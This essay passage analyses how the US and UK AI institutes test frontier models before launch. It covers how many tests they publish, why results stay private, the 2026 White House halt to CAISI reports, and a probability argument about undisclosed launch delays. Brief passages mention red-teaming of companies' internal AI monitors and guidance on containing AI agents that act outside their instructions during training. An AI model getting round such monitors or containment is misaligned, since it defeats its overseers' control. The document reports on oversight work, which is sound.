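Both institutes have tested many more models than they have reported on. The public cases understate the effect of testing if unpublished tests often changed launches, and overstate it if developers often ignored private warnings.

### Tests and public reports

CAISI has published only one count of its evaluations, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* (5 May 2026). It said it had completed more than 40 "such evaluations", some on models that were still unreleased. The preceding sentence of the announcement covers evaluations before launch, assessments after launch and other research, so the 40 are probably a mixture. CAISI has not published how many were pre-launch tests.

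UK AISI counts the models it has tested, and the total had reached 16 by November 2024. In October 2025 the AI minister, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence: Testing*, told Parliament that the total was over 30 and that the institute tests models both before and after deployment. Six months later Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence: Safety*, still gave the total as over 30, although the institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview in the meantime. So "over 30" is a minimum that ministers seldom update. The total also includes some open-source models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

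The table lists the institutes' own reports on named models that they tested, or may have tested, before launch. It draws on AISI's dated publication list and on the reports described in earlier sections.

| Report | Model | Institute | Tested before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Both | Yes |
| December 2024 | o1 | Both | Yes |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, with Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | Yes for Opus 4.5; not specified for the others |
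| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | UK AISI | Yes |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Not specified |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI | Yes |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | UK AISI | Not specified |

By the end of April 2026, UK AISI had reported on four models that it clearly tested before launch, out of more than 30 tested in all. The American centre had reported on two such models, both in 2024, against a count of more than 40 evaluations. Its later model reports that members of Congress have cited are about Chinese systems: DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which it tested with UK AISI, in July 2026. Neither company is among the five with CAISI agreements.

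Developers' system cards include some findings that UK AISI has not published itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have used them to report the institute's findings on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The cards contain much less about the findings of the American centre, CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found none, or it may have reported them only in private.

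UK AISI has also published combined results from two years of testing in its Frontier AI Trends Report. The government gave transparency as one reason for publishing them in its *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). Combined results inform the public about the general direction of the technology, but readers can't match them to particular launches.

### Why results stay private

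British ministers' standard answer to questions about individual models is that the government gives no "running commentary" on tests or access. In January 2026 a member of Parliament noted that Google DeepMind had given UK AISI early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave this answer, citing commercial and security sensitivities, and added that the institute publishes results where it can. In February Narayan (2026), in *Grok*, gave much the same reply when asked whether the institute had tested xAI's chatbot before launch.

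One reason to withhold test results is security. Attackers can use a working jailbreak until the developer fixes it, and often against other products after that. A detailed account of which pathogen-making steps a model can explain would help people who want to make a pathogen choose a model.

The commercial reason for secrecy applies even before there are results, because competitors who learn that testers have a new model can infer that a launch is probably close. Test records can also reveal how a company's safeguards work. Since developers provide access voluntarily, an institute has to consider whether publishing a result will lead the developer to withhold its next model. The American agreements do not provide for public transparency, and they allow testing in classified settings, where publication is even harder.

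Publication was also never the institutes' main purpose. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until then shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies.

These reasons justify withholding a lot of detail, but they are much less convincing for concealing, months after a launch, whether a test took place and whether the launch changed. Ministers have already made exceptions. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* reports that the government confirmed to Parliament that UK AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before they launched.

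Anthropic had already disclosed the institute's tests of Fable 5 in its system card, which presumably made the confirmation easier. The public seems to learn about a test mostly when the developer is willing to have it known, so the published tests are not a random sample. One would expect them to over-represent results that are favourable to the developer, though the reports on the upgraded Sonnet and GPT-6 Astra were unflattering.

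### The halt to CAISI's public reports

In June 2026 the White House reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the executive order of 2 June. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 9 June, citing people familiar with the matter, who said the instruction came from officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Hindustan Times carries the full article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Officials also had the centre take down its May announcement of agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The centre continued testing models and working with other agencies.

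A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that the whole administration was working closely together, without confirming or denying the instruction. Gizmodo got no immediate comment from the White House or CAISI for *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

Two members of Congress then raised the matter with the administration. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 26 June, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the commerce secretary in August to justify the halt by 1 September. He was particularly concerned that CAISI had stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The administration had directed CAISI in its own AI Action Plan to study these and publish its findings "as appropriate".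 Both men relied on press reports, so their letters don't independently confirm the story.

Later reporting provides better confirmation. Two sources familiar with the centre told Transformer in July that its testing and research continued as before, and the magazine also reported that the administration had stopped the centre's model reports. In November the Associated Press found that the centre was still not publishing its research. The AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), reports that the White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

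The centre seems to have stopped publishing only its own reports on particular models, so "stopped publishing its research" is a little too broad. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared in July, after the reported instruction. In October the centre, by then called CAISSI, issued guidance on AI incidents with two security agencies. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

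The halt removed less evidence about launches than the headlines suggested. CAISI had apparently published nothing about a pre-launch test of an American model since December 2024, eighteen months before the halt, so the main loss was the prospect that it would resume publishing. The halt also came in a year when the centre lost two directors. The White House forced out Collin Burns in April after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July.

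Transformer's account of the June export controls is a rare description of an unpublished test. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government had it switched off, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's technical capabilities. Yet the magazine concluded that these evaluations had little influence on the decision, which it attributed to a struggle among people close to the president. An outsider who knew only the timing might easily have concluded that the test caused the shutdown.

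### What silence can show

No public statement before CAISI's announcement of 5 May 2026 appears to attribute a launch delay to a government test. The 2024 joint reports and the two companies' September 2025 accounts do not, and Anthropic did not cite a government test as a reason for restricting Mythos Preview in April. This finding is provisional, since an obscure document could still contain such a statement.

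How much the absence of known delays proves depends on how likely that absence would be if tests sometimes delayed launches. Let *p* be the probability that a test delays a launch, and *d* the probability that such a delay becomes public. A single test then produces a publicly known delay with probability *pd*. If the tests are independent, the chance that *n* of them produce no known delay is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

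With 40 tests, the chance of complete silence falls to 5% when *pd* is about 7%, and is lower still if *pd* is higher. The upper limit on *pd* at 95% confidence is therefore about 7%. With only ten tests, the limit is about 26%.

The lack of public reports limits only the product of *p* and *d*. Learning anything about *p* requires assuming a value for *d*, and the values below are invented for illustration.

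| Chance that a delay becomes public (*d*) | Highest *p* consistent with silence, 40 tests | Highest *p* consistent with silence, 10 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 72% | No limit |
| 0.5 | 14% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 29% |

In the top row, up to about 29 of the 40 tests could have delayed a launch before the silence became surprising enough to rule that out. If *d* were below 7%, all 40 could have. In the bottom row, the same silence limits the delays to about three of the 40 tests.

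Suppose someone claims that a fifth of the tests delayed a launch. If only one delay in ten becomes public, there is about a 45% chance that 40 tests would produce no publicly known delays, so the lack of reports is weak evidence against the claim. If nine in ten become public, that chance falls below one in a thousand, and the claim is almost certainly wrong.

*d* must depend on the delay. A company that has promised customers a product in June can't easily hide a delay until September, but hardly anyone outside would notice if an unannounced launch slipped by a week. OpenAI disclosed the government's part in the GPT-5.6 delay on the day the delay began, which suggests a high *d* for large interventions by senior officials. But this is poor evidence about *d* for quiet conversations between an engineer and a tester.

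*n* is also doubtful, and 40 is almost certainly too high. A test of a model already on sale could not delay its launch, and CAISI had no access agreement with DeepSeek under which it could seek a delay. The unreleased models are harder to classify. On 5 May some may have been waiting for an ordinary launch, and others may never have been meant for sale. A model that a developer had shelved because of CAISI's findings would also have been in this group, and the announcement would not let us tell it apart from the others.

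The tests are also not independent. Several may concern versions of one model, and a company that never discusses its launch plans will disclose nothing about any of its tests. Forty tests of a few companies' products therefore provide less information than the formula assumes. The column for ten tests may be more accurate, though ten is also a guess. A single overlooked disclosure would also raise the limit on *pd* for 40 tests from about 7% to about 11%.

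The lack of public reports about these tests is fair evidence that government testing did not routinely cause long delays to announced products before May 2026, but it is almost no evidence about short delays. It also cannot show that developers acted on the warnings they received, because a company that ignored a private warning has no reason to say so, and an institute that wants access to the next model has little reason to disclose it.

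Developers probably repaired safeguards more often than the published examples suggest, since OpenAI described only some of the changes that followed UK AISI's reports in 2025. Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that the institute's testing had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (*Artificial Intelligence: National Security*, 2026). Engineers can fix many such faults without changing a launch date, so outsiders would not notice the fixes.

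### Effects that leave no trace

Testing could also change a release without finding anything, if developers strengthen their safeguards because they expect a test. There is little evidence for this, and most of it is predictions. The AI analysts the Journal consulted thought the June 2026 order could affect how companies plan releases, if companies feared that national-security officials would judge a model risky and slow its release. No developer appears to have said that it improved a safeguard because a government test was coming.

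Expecting a review might also make a developer less careful. The developer could rush to release a model before a new procedure begins, which is roughly what officials accused Anthropic of doing with Fable 5. A completed test could also speed up a launch if a reassuring result persuades a hesitant company to go ahead. Testing may therefore have led to haste as well as caution that the public record doesn't show.

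The institutes' methods and tools may have spread further than their tests. UK AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for free in April 2024, and later added dozens of ready-made evaluations and parts of the engineering system behind its own work. It has also published principles for testing safeguards and an example of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer can use this material to find and fix a weakness months before any government tester sees the model, and the institute would deserve some credit for that fix.

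The tools' existence is well documented, but their effect on launches is not. AISI's publication list does not identify a launch that changed because a developer used them. The closest evidence is from July 2026, when UK AISI reported that one of its teams had been attacking the monitors AI companies use internally to watch their own systems, in order to find weak points. So some companies have let the institute examine protections that customers never see. A better monitor could catch a fault well before the model is released.

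American guidance could work in a similar way. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026) recommends ten voluntary practices for companies whose AI agents act outside their instructions during training or tests. One is to verify and strengthen the agents' containment before letting them resume. A company that followed this advice might pause a training run and finish the model two weeks late, and it would have no particular reason to mention the guidance. The document also advises companies to share information about incidents publicly, which seems inconsistent with the silence about the centre's own model tests.

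Finally, a developer could drop a plan so early that the public never hears of it. For example, it might decide not to offer a planned feature after finding that an early checkpoint is alarmingly good at designing toxins. In February, Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) hearing that UK AISI assesses models before release and helps developers reduce the risks. He was replying to Baroness Chakrabarti's observation that Britain has no system of prior approval for AI like the one for medicines. The continuing access that Anthropic described in 2025 would make such an early change possible, but there is no public example of one.

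Some unseen benefits of testing don't involve the release. After testing Mythos and Fable, the British government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on basic protections. A hospital that updated its software on this advice would be safer even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

Sceptics are right that none of these possible effects should count as a demonstrated change to a launch, because nobody can observe them. An institute with no influence could also claim that companies behave better because it exists, and the public record would look the same. But the lack of public evidence doesn't show that the institutes had no effect, just as the lack of a published delay doesn't show that no launch was delayed.

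Researchers could test some of these claims. Three developers signed agreements with CAISI in May 2026, and if the prospect of testing improves safeguards, their products should since have become harder to jailbreak by a wider margin than those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had agreements. The comparison would be rough, because the June order and the action against Anthropic followed within weeks and affected every developer's incentives, and because UK AISI had already tested some of the three developers' models.

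A simpler remedy is for each institute to publish each year how many models it tested before launch, how many times it reported a serious weakness, and how many times the developer then changed the safeguards, the access or the launch date. It could do so without naming a company or describing an attack. These totals would replace the invented values of *d* with a count, and the institutes and developers already have most of the records needed to produce it.
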